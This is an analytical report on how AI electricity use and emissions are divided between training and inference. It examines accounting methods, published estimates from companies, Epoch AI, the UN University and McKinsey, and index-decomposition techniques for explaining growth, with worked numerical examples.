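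For commercial services, Llopis-Garcia assigns idle power to inference, because training jobs can wait in a queue. If servers are idle 25% of the time and draw 30% of their normal power while idle, this adds 10% to the energy assigned to inference. With 40% idle time, it adds 20%. The rule is harder to apply when training jobs run on the spare servers at night.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide a shared impact among activities. It adds the activities one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one increases the total. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) describes its use for dividing emissions among jobs in cloud data centres. Suppose inference needs 100 servers by day, and training needs 60 and can run entirely at night, so together they need 100. If inference comes first, it adds 100 servers and training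 adds none. If training comes first, it adds 60 and inference adds 40. The averages are 70 for inference and 30 for training. The calculation gets long with many activities, and it requires estimating how many servers each combination would need.

Hardware can also be put to different uses during its life. Léobet and colleagues spread the manufacture of Jean Zay's computing nodes over six years of intensive use and four of lighter use. If they had counted only the first six, the footprint per GPU-hour would have been about 41 grams, and Lucie's footprint would have risen from 21.1 to 23.6 tonnes. If a company trains models on its servers for three years, with the servers busy 90% of the time, then uses them for inference for two years at 60%, training's share of the manufacturing impact is 60% by calendar time and 69% by busy hours.

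Replacing servers early spreads the impact of manufacturing them over fewer hours of use. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, weighed this against the energy that newer chips save in small-scale training. They found that the benefit of upgrading depended strongly on location, how heavily people used the machines, and whether the workload grew to fill the new capacity.

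### Sharing what happened or predicting what would change

All these rules belong to attributional assessment, which divides the impacts of an existing system among its products or activities. Consequential assessment estimates what a decision would change. In their study of Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues define it more narrowly, as predicting the effects of introducing a product. Training can get a large share of the impacts in an attributional assessment and none in a consequential one.

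The illustrative model above uses 12.3 GWh for development and training and answers 10 billion prompts over its lifetime. An attributional account assigns each prompt 1.47 Wh, made up of 0.24 Wh for inference and 1.23 Wh for building the model. Sending one more prompt adds at most about 0.24 Wh, because the training has already taken place and some of the 0.24 Wh is for idle machines that would be running anyway.

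A large increase in traffic, by contrast, could lead the company to buy servers, and the extra revenue might pay for training a bigger model. A consequential study of a billion extra prompts a day would have to include those effects, which depend on business decisions and can't be measured with a power meter.

The effect of a company's decision not to train a model also depends on what happens instead. An attributional account assigns 12.3 GWh to a model with Olmo 3's footprint before anyone uses it. Cancelling the model would save that much electricity if the chips stayed off, but almost none if the company used them for other experiments. Cancelling a model could also increase energy use. Suppose one of the students in the distillation example answers 10 billion prompts at 0.1 Wh each, and users would otherwise have sent them to the teacher at 0.5 Wh each. Not making the student would save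 1 GWh of distillation but add 4 GWh of inference.

Attributional accounting is better for dividing an annual total because its shares add up to that total, while the estimated effects of removing each activity generally do not. In the example with 100 shared servers, removing inference would save 40 servers and removing training would save none, which leaves 60 assigned to neither. But a regulator deciding whether to discourage large training runs needs to know what effect that would have, and an attributional share can be a poor guide to it.

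Company accounts are attributional. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) describes how Google allocates emissions from its data centres' electricity among its teams, products and customers, and mentions "causal estimates" only as a possible future development. No one appears to have published a consequential assessment of training a large model.

### Mistral's assessment of Large 2

The French developer Mistral published one of the few life cycle assessments of a commercial language model. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the result. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these figures:

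| | Mistral Large 2 | One 400-token answer from Le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 t | 1.14 g |
| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL |
| Minerals and metals (antimony equivalent) | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

The electricity emissions are location-based, and the figures include server manufacturing. Mistral approximated the impact of making GPUs because no reliable inventory exists.

Mistral describes the first column as the footprint of training, but also as the impacts Large 2 had generated "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a training footprint would not depend on months of usage, and Mistral had released Large 2 only six months earlier, in July 2024. The 18 months may include development, or the use of earlier models.

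An infographic accompanying the figures, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) transcribed, assigns 85.5% of greenhouse gas emissions to "Model training & inference", 11% to making and disposing of the servers, and 3% to users' equipment. Willison complained that combining training and inference hides the split people most often ask about.

Mistral's published figures aren't enough to calculate the split between training and inference. If all 20,400 tonnes came from training, inference would produce the same amount after about 18 billion answers of 400 tokens. If the total includes inference, the split depends on how many answers the model generated, which Mistral doesn't report. Five billion answers would account for 28% of the total, and 15 billion for 84%.

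Mistral proposes three indicators for the industry: the total impact of training a model, the additional impact of each use, and inference's share of the total life-cycle impact. It suggests making the first two mandatory and keeping the third, which separates inference from the rest of the life cycle, for internal use with optional disclosure.

How hardware is divided matters more for some impacts than for others. In the breakdown, servers account for 11% of the greenhouse gases but 61% of the minerals and metals, while running them for training and inference accounts for 29% of the minerals and metals. Switching from time shares to energy shares might barely change the carbon split but substantially change the materials split.

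### Accounts kept by buyers

Companies that buy AI services have to account for them too. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate reports, emissions from a company's own fuel are Scope 1, those from its purchased electricity are Scope 2, and those elsewhere in its supply chain are Scope 3. An AI subscription normally belongs in Scope 3, but many companies leave it out or multiply what they spent by the computer services industry's average emissions per unit of spending. Llopis-Garcia calculates that the spending method gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the estimate based on physical data.

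The alternative is to start from billed tokens. Llopis-Garcia counts an input token as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05, to reflect their energy use, and multiplies the weighted total by factors for electricity, server manufacture and data-centre construction. A separate amount for final training is added for every billed token, whatever its type. For a medium-sized model on the world's average grid, the result is 0.039 kg per million billed tokens at a typical mix of token types. Including all development instead of only final training makes this figure 1.5 to 2.9 times as large.

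Allocating training emissions per token gives training a larger share of a request's emissions when most of the tokens are cached, because cached tokens need little energy but count in full towards training. Under the method's factors, training accounts for about 7% of the emissions from a short chat exchange with 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens. It accounts for about 30% of the emissions from a typical coding agent request, which has 84,600 input tokens, most of them cached, and only 400 output tokens. Allocating training emissions per request, or per weighted token, would give different shares.

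*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares methods of estimating emissions for a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The spending average gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions, token counts give 3.7 to 5.4, and figures from the provider would give 3.2 to 4.5. The framework reports training emissions separately, so a buyer can tell whether the result changed because of its own use or because of a new assumption about the model's lifetime tokens.

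The same emissions then appear in several companies' reports. Emissions from a provider's electricity count in its own Scope 2 and in its customers' Scope 3. This overlap is deliberate, since both can act to reduce the emissions. If a software company resells the service as part of an office program, the emissions also appear in its Scope 3. Adding up all these reports to estimate AI's total would therefore count the same emissions two or three times.

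Customers' accounts can also add up to too little. Llopis-Garcia warns that they need not match any provider's total. Suppose a model took 100 GWh to train and customers spread this over an expected 1,000 trillion tokens, but the provider retires it after 400 trillion. Even if every user kept accounts, they would leave out 60 GWh. In practice they would leave out more, because people who use free chatbots don't file emissions reports.

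## What the published estimates of the split show

Published estimates of inference's share of AI computing run from 5% to 90%. The lowest comes from the accounts of Z.ai, one of three model developers whose spending Epoch AI has broken down. The highest comes from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) measured the split at Google in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Wu and colleagues published an estimate for Meta, and McKinsey's *The future AI workload* gives a modelled estimate for the whole world.

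| Source | Period | Covers | Quantity divided | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | published 2022 | Meta | power capacity | 70% |
| Patterson and colleagues | 2019 to 2021 | Google | energy | about 60% |
| Aczel and colleagues | published 2026 | world | energy | 80–90% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | OpenAI | computing | about 50% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Anthropic | spending | 40% |
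| Epoch AI | January to September 2025 | MiniMax | spending | 21% |
| Epoch AI | January to June 2025 | Z.ai | spending | 5% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | world | power capacity | 47% |
| McKinsey | 2030 (forecast) | world | power capacity | 60% |

The remainder in each row is development and training, as each source defines them. Only the Google figure comes from a company measuring its own energy use.

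### Meta and Google before ChatGPT

Wu and colleagues report a ratio of 10:20:70 for experimentation, training and inference at Meta. The ratio divides power capacity, the electricity supply set aside for each group of machines, rather than measured energy use. Inference capacity has to cover the busiest hour of the day, so some of it normally goes unused. If Meta's inference machines used an average of 50% of their capacity and the others used 85%, inference would have taken 58% of the energy. If those percentages were reversed, it would have taken 80%. The ratio also comes from a company that used AI mainly to rank posts and adverts.

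For one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, Patterson and colleagues measured the energy used by all of Google's AI chips, the servers and network equipment dedicated to them, and the associated data-centre overhead. Some inference ran on ordinary processors, so they also measured the processor time used by the software that runs models and converted it to energy using power-sensor readings. AI used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in each of the three weeks. About three-fifths of that was inference and two-fifths was training.

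Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020. If the April week was typical, inference used 0.9 to 1.4 TWh that year and training used 0.6 to 0.9 TWh. Based on Patterson and colleagues' figures, training GLaM, a language model with seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, used about 0.6 GWh, a thousandth of the training total or less. Most of Google's training energy must have gone to a very large number of less well-known jobs.

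The 60% figure probably overestimates deployment inference a little. Google sorted its computing by the kind of run and included research and testing, so a trial run of an unreleased model counted as inference. Patterson and colleagues also expect they overestimated inference on ordinary processors, because other programs use some of the same software. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published a newer company-wide split.

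### The claim that inference takes 80 to 90%

Aczel and colleagues cite an earlier publication for their range and do not derive it themselves. MIT Technology Review published the same range in 2025, but as a share of computing power rather than energy.

Claims that inference makes up most machine-learning work go back at least to 2019. In March of that year, Nvidia estimated the share at 80–90%, as Amazon's cloud business prepared to offer customers a new Nvidia inference chip. In December, Amazon put inference at 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud when it launched servers with its own inference chip. Several Google researchers quoted both figures in a 2021 paper on training emissions, a year before they published their own measurement of about 60%.

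The UN University's figure may come from the two vendors' statements, though this history doesn't prove it. The numbers match, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of the world's AI energy use that could have produced them independently. But the quantity they describe has changed. Nvidia described workload and Amazon described demand, later writers applied the numbers to computing power, and Aczel and colleagues apply the range to energy.

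The 2019 statements are reasonable evidence that cloud customers at the time ran models far more than they trained them. Most businesses that rent AI servers operate a product and do little research. But both companies had inference chips to sell, and their statements didn't cover laboratories that train large models on their own clusters or under private contracts.

Other figures in Aczel and colleagues' report are not enough to check the split, because the report itemises almost none of the computing on either side. They put AI's electricity use in 2025 at about 93 TWh, which would mean 74 to 84 TWh for inference and 9 to 19 TWh for training. ChatGPT is the only service whose text traffic they convert to annual energy. At 2.5 billion prompts a day and 0.42 Wh each, that traffic uses 0.38 TWh a year, about half a percent of the inference total. They estimate that training a model like GPT-5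 takes 100 GWh, so the training total would be enough for 93 to 186 such models in a year.

### What model developers spend

The split looks very different when measured by spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first six months.

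The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, so the spending totals are fairly reliable. But Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research and development compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, slightly less than the $142 million here for the last nine of those months. At least one of the two figures must omit some spending or be based on a different definition of the category.

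Neither company is typical of the industry. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the half-year and had only $27 million in revenue, so it was still mostly a research organisation. Both companies also release models that anyone can download. When another firm runs one of those models, that firm pays for the inference, but Z.ai or MiniMax still bears the cost of developing the model.

Anthropic's numbers are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. The $4.1 billion for training is a reported figure. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that the direct costs of serving customers were 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue. An error of five percentage points in the margin would change inference's share of compute spending by only about two points. A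 bigger risk is that the direct costs include something other than computing, such as the share of sales that Anthropic pays to cloud companies, or leave out inference for people who use Claude for free.

The total, at least, agrees with other reporting. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. That would put Anthropic's spending somewhat above $6.4 billion, close to the $6.8 billion sum of the two parts.

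OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference and half for research and development, which had the larger share in 2024. But OpenAI's half isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 40%. Both companies sell their models directly and through larger firms' clouds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind its cloud sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers and gave OpenAI a fifth of the revenue.

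Epoch AI estimates that the computing Microsoft used this way, all of it inference, might add 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. With OpenAI's own computing split 50-50, adding 25% raises the inference share to 60% (75 units out of 125), and adding 50% raises it to 67%. On a like-for-like basis, OpenAI probably used well over half of its computing to serve customers in 2025, while Anthropic used well under half.

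### Anthropic's share prospectus

Audited accounts could replace some of this guesswork. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026 and had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by 17 November. The main expense figure combines training and inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this figure was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier.

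Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that the filing does not disclose how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers, what each token costs to serve, or how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use. Multiplying the number of tokens by the cost per token would give the cost of inference, and subtracting that from the $8.945 billion would give a rough figure for everything else. Strauss and O'Reilly want the information for investors, and compare it with the production volumes and costs per barrel that American oil companies must publish.

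A profit margin might provide an indirect estimate of inference's share. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* connects an 85% margin with the prospectus. If that margin is the part of revenue left after paying for inference, and it held throughout the first half of 2026, inference would have cost 15% of $16.3 billion, or about $2.4 billion. That would be 27% of the compute and infrastructure expense, a lower share than in 2025 even though revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year. However, companies define margins differently, and a margin that excluded the cost of serving free users would make the estimate for inference too low.

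### From dollars to kilowatt-hours

A spending split becomes an energy split only with assumptions about the price of a chip's time and the power the chip draws:

energy = (spending ÷ price per GPU-hour) × average power, including overhead

To use Anthropic's 2025 spending as an example, we assume that all the computing ran on H100 chips with the power draw and overheads of Olmo 3's pretraining. Each busy chip then accounts for 1.36 kWh an hour, and we assume that an idle chip accounts for 30% of that. Utilisation here means the share of rented hours in which a chip is busy.

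| Assumptions | Research and development | Inference | Inference's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at $2 an hour and 75% busy | 2.3 TWh | 1.5 TWh | 40% |
| Inference at $3, otherwise the same | 2.3 TWh | 1.0 TWh | 31% |
| Research and development at $3, otherwise the same | 1.5 TWh | 1.5 TWh | 50% |
| Research and development at $2 and 90% busy, inference at $3 and 50% busy | 2.6 TWh | 0.8 TWh | 23% |
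| Research and development at $3 and 50% busy, inference at $2 and 90% busy | 1.2 TWh | 1.7 TWh | 59% |

When price and chip utilization are the same for both activities, the energy split equals the spending split. The last two rows combine differences that all shift the energy split in the same direction, so they are close to the limits these assumptions allow.

Such a price gap is realistic. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly's growth rates imply total compute costs of roughly $9.8 billion that quarter, so about half of the spending was at the higher price. If Anthropic rented the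 extra chips because customers arrived faster than expected, most of the premium went to inference, and inference's share of spending would overstate its share of energy use. The company has not said which activity used the extra chips.

The gap may not last. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. Anthropic is also leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounting rules spread the cost of such equipment over several years. Dollars per kilowatt-hour may therefore change after 2025 for reasons unrelated to how Anthropic uses its chips.

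The totals in the table are less reliable than the shares. According to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If its capacity averaged half of that over the year, running at full power would have used 6.1 TWh, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 TWh in the table. The table also uses an H100's price and power as stand-ins for those of the many Amazon and Google chips Anthropic rents. Using the right values would change both columns, but it would change the shares only if research and inference used different mixes of chips.

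Even so, this spending is hard to reconcile with the UN University's range. For inference to take 80% of Anthropic's energy, a dollar spent on inference would have to buy six times as much electricity as a dollar spent on research and development. In the most favourable row of the table, it buys a little over twice as much.

Llopis-Garcia's three estimates put development and training at 40% to 71% of the combined energy. They suggest the same conclusion, though two of them are also based on spending or capacity.

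### Why the estimates conflict

One possible reason is that the big laboratories are unusual and most AI computing happens elsewhere. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, which count each chip according to its peak speed relative to an H100. Its median estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
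| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million |

Together these come to 6.1 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes about three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five laboratories would have had 38% of the running chips in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half, though it is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips between their laboratories and their other operations.

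So the laboratories' split cannot simply stand for the world's. How far the rest of the world could move the average is a matter of arithmetic. With the laboratories at 38% of capacity, inference's share of the world's AI capacity would be:

| | Rest of the world 60% inference | Rest of the world 70% | Rest of the world 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories 40% inference | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| Laboratories 50% | 56% | 62% | 72% |
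| Laboratories 60% | 60% | 66% | 76% |

The 60% and 70% columns use the old Google and Meta shares, and the 85% column uses the midpoint of the disputed range. None of the combinations gives a worldwide inference share as high as 80%. If the laboratories used half of their capacity for inference, everyone else would have to use more than 98% of theirs for the worldwide share to reach 80%, and even 100% would not bring it to 90%. Everyone else includes smaller model developers, which can use much of their computing for research, as the examples of MiniMax and Z.ai show.

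Recommendation and advertising systems use a lot of chips. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and outside estimates that Epoch AI cites assigned roughly half of Meta's to recommendation in mid-2025. It isn't clear that these systems are mostly inference, although people who expect inference to dominate often mention them. Wu and colleagues found that training and inference caused about equal emissions for Meta's recommendation models, because those models need constant retraining. If that is still true, recommendation systems would pull inference's average share worldwide down towards half.

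AI's share of computing can differ greatly depending on whether a source measures energy or counts calculations. Patterson and colleagues report that AI took 10–15% of Google's energy but performed 70–80% of the company's calculations in the same weeks. At the midpoints of those ranges, AI's share of calculations was six times its share of energy. A calculation in Google's other work took about 21 times as much energy as one in AI, because AI chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations very efficiently.

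The gap between training and inference is smaller but works in a similar way. Epoch AI assumes that inference achieves a lower fraction of a chip's peak speed than training does, because inference often leaves the chip waiting for data from memory. If training ran at 30% of peak and inference at 10%, with the same power draw, a company that used equal energy for both would do only a quarter of its calculations for inference. An estimate based on calculations would then understate inference's share of energy, so this difference cannot explain why the spending data give a share so much lower than the 80–90% claim.

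The definition of training can explain the difference. If final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, comparing inference with those runs alone would give inference a 91% share. Applying the same proportion to Anthropic's spending gives 87%. These figures are within or just above the 80–90% range, even though both companies put half or more of their own computing into building models.

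This doesn't show that Nvidia, Amazon or the UN University left out development, deliberately or otherwise. Excluding development also doesn't bring inference's share close to 90% at every company. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute, and inference would have only 54% of a total that counted just those runs and inference. At Z.ai it would have 29%. For the largest laboratories, though, inference can take half of the compute when all development is counted and nearly 90% when only final runs are, on the same machines in the same year. A single year's split also depends on how fast each activity is growing, which can make a young service look research-heavy.

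### Forecasts of the split

McKinsey forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2030 and make up more than half of AI computing. The forecast splits data-centre demand measured in gigawatts, not energy used. McKinsey advises companies that build, finance and lease data centres, and those companies stand to benefit if people expect demand to last.

| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
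| AI inference | 20.9 GW | 93.3 GW | 35% |
| AI training | 23.1 GW | 62.2 GW | 22% |
| Other work | 38.3 GW | 63.5 GW | 11% |

The wording makes the change sound further off than the figures imply. In 2025 inference was only 10% behind training, and at the growth rates in the table it would catch up in 2026. The year 2030 is just the end of the forecast. McKinsey's text also puts inference at 30–40% of all data-centre demand in 2030, while its chart shows 93.3 of 219 gigawatts, or 43%.

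The forecast could be wrong if a few laboratories come to hold most of the world's AI computing and keep using much of it for research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world total, which includes them, triples. They would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI does not treat this as a prediction, and doubts that such growth could continue without an enormous rise in investment. But if laboratories came to hold 80% of capacity and still used half of it for research and development, with the rest of the world at 70% inference, the world's inference share would be 54%, below both the 62% in the table of combinations above and McKinsey's 60%. For inference's share to rise, the laboratories would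 have to devote more of their computing to it, as OpenAI did between 2024 and 2025.

McKinsey's starting point also conflicts with the claim that inference already takes 80–90% of AI's energy. At 80%, 20.9 gigawatts of inference capacity would have to use four times as much energy as 23.1 gigawatts of training capacity. Even if every inference server ran at full power all year, training clusters would have to average less than a quarter of full power, but companies that pay billions of dollars for those clusters have a strong reason to keep them running.

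## Attributing growth, as opposed to dividing a total

Suppose development, final training and retraining together use 40 TWh in one year and 60 TWh in the next, while inference grows from 60 TWh to 140 TWh. Inference's share of the total rises from 60% to 70%, but inference accounts for 80 of the 100 TWh of growth, or 80%.

The largest component can also contribute little. If inference had gone from 70 to 80 TWh and training from 30 to 60, inference would still have made up 57% of the second year's total, but only a quarter of the increase. The general rule is:

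contribution to growth = share in the first year × component's growth rate ÷ total's growth rate

In the first example, that is 60% × 133% ÷ 100% = 80%. A component's share of the growth is larger than its starting share whenever it grows faster than the total. Data centres, for instance, used about 1.35% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their consumption rose by 17% in 2025 while global demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so they accounted for about 8% of the global increase.

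An estimate of the split that is accurate enough for dividing a total can still be useless for explaining growth, because the calculation magnifies small errors. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. A total that grows by 50% goes from two units to three, so inference's share of the growth is three times its new share of the total minus twice its old share. If inference's share of the total was 60% in both years, it supplied 60% of the growth. An analyst whose estimate was five points too low for the first year and five points too high for the second would get 85%, and one with the reverse errors would get 35%. Published estimates of the split differ by much more than five points.

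### Splitting a change into factors

Knowing that inference supplied 80 TWh of growth doesn't show whether people made more requests or each request took more energy. Energy economists answer such questions with index decomposition, which starts by writing a total as a product of factors. The best-known example is the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ emissions ÷ energy)

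The identity is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except emissions. Its use is in comparing two dates, when an analyst can ask how much of the change in emissions came from each factor. The equivalents for AI are:

inference energy = requests × energy per request

training energy = runs × computation per run × energy per computation

The runs have to include experiments and retraining as well as final runs.

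The factors multiply, but their contributions should add up to the change. The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), which B. W. Ang and colleagues in Singapore developed around the turn of the century, achieves this with logarithms:

effect of a factor = L × ln(new value ÷ old value)

L = (new total − old total) ÷ ln(new total ÷ old total)

L is the logarithmic mean of the two totals and always lies between them. If requests quadruple while inference energy rises from 60 to 140 TWh, energy per request falls to 58% of its old value, and L is 80 ÷ ln(2.33) = 94.4 TWh.

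- More requests: 94.4 × ln(4) = +131 TWh
- Less energy per request: 94.4 × ln(0.583) = −51 TWh

The two effects sum to the actual increase of 80 TWh. The same method works for training. If the number of training runs rises by 25%, computation per run doubles and energy per computation falls by 40%, the energy used for training rises from 40 to 60 TWh. The extra runs add 11 TWh, the larger runs add 34 TWh and the more efficient hardware removes 25 TWh. Effects can also be added across components, so these three and the earlier two account for all 100 TWh of growth.

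Other methods give different numbers for the same data. If requests had quadrupled with no change in energy per request, inference energy use would have grown by 180 TWh. If energy per request had fallen with no extra requests, it would have dropped by 25 TWh. These effects add up to +155 TWh, but the total change was +80 TWh. The remaining −75 TWh is the interaction term, the energy saved on the additional requests. It exists only because both factors changed, and methods differ in how they treat it.

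| Method | More requests | Less energy per request | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's values (Laspeyres) | +180 | −25 | −75 |
| Second year's values (Paasche) | +105 | −100 | +75 |
| Shapley | +142.5 | −62.5 | 0 |
| LMDI | +131 | −51 | 0 |

The Shapley method, used earlier to divide 100 shared servers between training and inference, here splits the interaction equally between the two factors. LMDI gives the result that would follow if both factors had changed at a constant percentage rate throughout the period. No measurement could show that either method is correct. The results differ widely here because the changes are large. The difference shrinks if the analyst decomposes each quarter separately and adds up the results, which matters for AI because usage can multiply within a year.

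### When the mix of requests changes

"Energy per request" combines two things, how efficiently a service handles each kind of request and which kinds people make. Suppose the 60 TWh in the first year came from 95 billion light requests at 0.4 Wh and 5 billion heavy ones at 4.4 Wh, with everything multiplied by a thousand to reach terawatt-hours. In the second year the energy of both kinds halves, total requests quadruple, and heavy requests go from 5% to 7.5% of them. Inference then uses 140 TWh, as before. Adding the mix as a third factor and applying LMDI to each kind of request gives:

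| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| More requests | +130 TWh |
| Heavier mix | +15 TWh |
| Less energy for each kind of request | −65 TWh |

The two-factor version showed efficiency removing 51 TWh. The real improvement was larger, and the heavier mix hid part of it.

The IEA names the same three influences on AI's energy demand: efficiency, uptake, and new capabilities that bring more energy-intensive uses. The Bipartisan Policy Center's older guide, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), lists only two, growth in computing services and improvements in efficiency, and describes both as deeply uncertain.

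*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models AI use at Australian universities and suggests how much the mix could matter. In the model, inference for a university of 20,000 students uses 17.3 MWh a year now and 287.4 MWh in a high-use scenario for 2030. Multiplying visible prompts by one "typical" energy figure underestimates the total by a factor of about 3.4 now and about 15 in 2030, because a few requests are very heavy and agents make extra calls that users never see. If the typical figure is the same in both years, LMDI assigns about 127 MWh of the increase to more prompts and 143 MWh to heavier tasks and extra calls per prompt, so tracking only the number of prompts would miss roughly half of the modelled growth. The scenario is not a forecast, and its 2030 range runs from 42 to 831 MWh.

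Uses that didn't exist in the first year are a problem because the logarithm of a ratio containing zero is undefined. Analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number, which assigns virtually all of the new use's energy to volume. If the first year predated coding agents, for example, the energy growth they caused would be attributed to more requests, even though each coding task may use hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer.

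### What the available figures can explain

Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, publish enough data to decompose the IEA's own growth figures, though not by purpose. Their tables give the installed capacity of computing equipment, the electricity it uses and the total including cooling and other overhead. The totals are 416 TWh for 2024, 485 for 2025 and 945 for 2030 in the central projection. Applying LMDI gives:

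| Factor, all data centres | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing capacity | +84 TWh | +519 TWh |
| Less electricity per unit of capacity | −5 TWh | −14 TWh |
| Lower PUE | −10 TWh | −45 TWh |
| Total change | +69 TWh | +460 TWh |

The −5 is within the rounding error of the published capacities. It is clear enough that operators installed more machines and that better cooling offset a little of the increase. But neither the capacity figures nor the server shipments behind the projection are broken down into training and inference, so an analyst can't derive a forecast of requests or training runs from them.

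In this projection, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rises from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. That increase accounts for two-thirds of the growth in all data centres' electricity use, compared with about three-quarters of the growth in 2025. AI-focused data centres' share of the total rises from a third to a half. The projection implies that growth in their electricity use slows from 50% in 2025 to an average of 25% a year. Annual shipments of AI chips rise only 2.2-fold, but electricity use can triple because it depends on all the chips in service. The IEA's later estimate of roughly 1,000 TWh for all data centres in 2030 would require somewhat faster growth.

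Dividing the extra 310 TWh between training and inference requires knowing their shares of energy use at both dates. McKinsey forecasts that inference will grow from 47% of AI capacity in 2025 to 60% in 2030. If shares of energy matched shares of capacity, inference would account for about 205 TWh of the increase, or 66%. If inference instead fell from 60% to 50% because the big laboratories came to hold more of the world's chips, it would account for 45%. Both results depend on assumed energy shares rather than measured ones.

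Usage figures look more promising than they are. Major model providers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over about a year, according to the IEA. Combining either with the 50% rise in AI-focused consumption produces a tidy decomposition:

| Measure of use | Effect of more use | Effect of less energy per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Active users (×3) | +140 TWh | −88 TWh |
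| Revenue (×5) | +205 TWh | −153 TWh |

Both rows add up to the actual increase of 52 TWh, but neither shows what caused it. The electricity figure includes training, recommendation systems and work unrelated to AI, while the user and revenue figures cover only a handful of companies. The "energy per user" that appears to have halved therefore doesn't measure the energy used to serve a user.

Better data exist for one part of training's growth, the power needed to train a leading model, which has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky. Spencer and Singh put the improvement in leading AI chips at 30–40% more performance per watt each year. Suppose the power needed for a training run rises from 100 to 200 megawatts in a year, while chips improve by 35% and run at the same fraction of their peak speed. The rate of computation must then have risen by a factor of 2.7. LMDI assigns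 +143 megawatts to faster computation and −43 to better chips. Spencer and Singh also cite research that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. Together with the better chips, that would let a developer match last year's model with about a quarter of the energy, but developers mostly used the gains to build more capable models.

Growth in the power drawn by the largest training runs doesn't establish how much training energy grew, though, because the length and number of runs can also change. Grok 4's final run used 0.31 TWh. If five laboratories each trained a model that used this much energy in 2025, and one that used half as much the year before, final runs would explain about 0.8 of the 52 TWh of growth. If final runs were a tenth of all research and development computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, research and development as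 a whole would explain nearly 8 TWh, or 15%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much energy experiments use, for which no industry-wide figures exist.

The missing terms are easier to see side by side:

| Factor | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | ChatGPT: 1 billion a day in December 2024, 2.5 billion in July 2025 | Other services, automatic requests, types of request |
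| Energy per request | Median Gemini text prompt: 33-fold fall in a year | The average, and all heavier uses |
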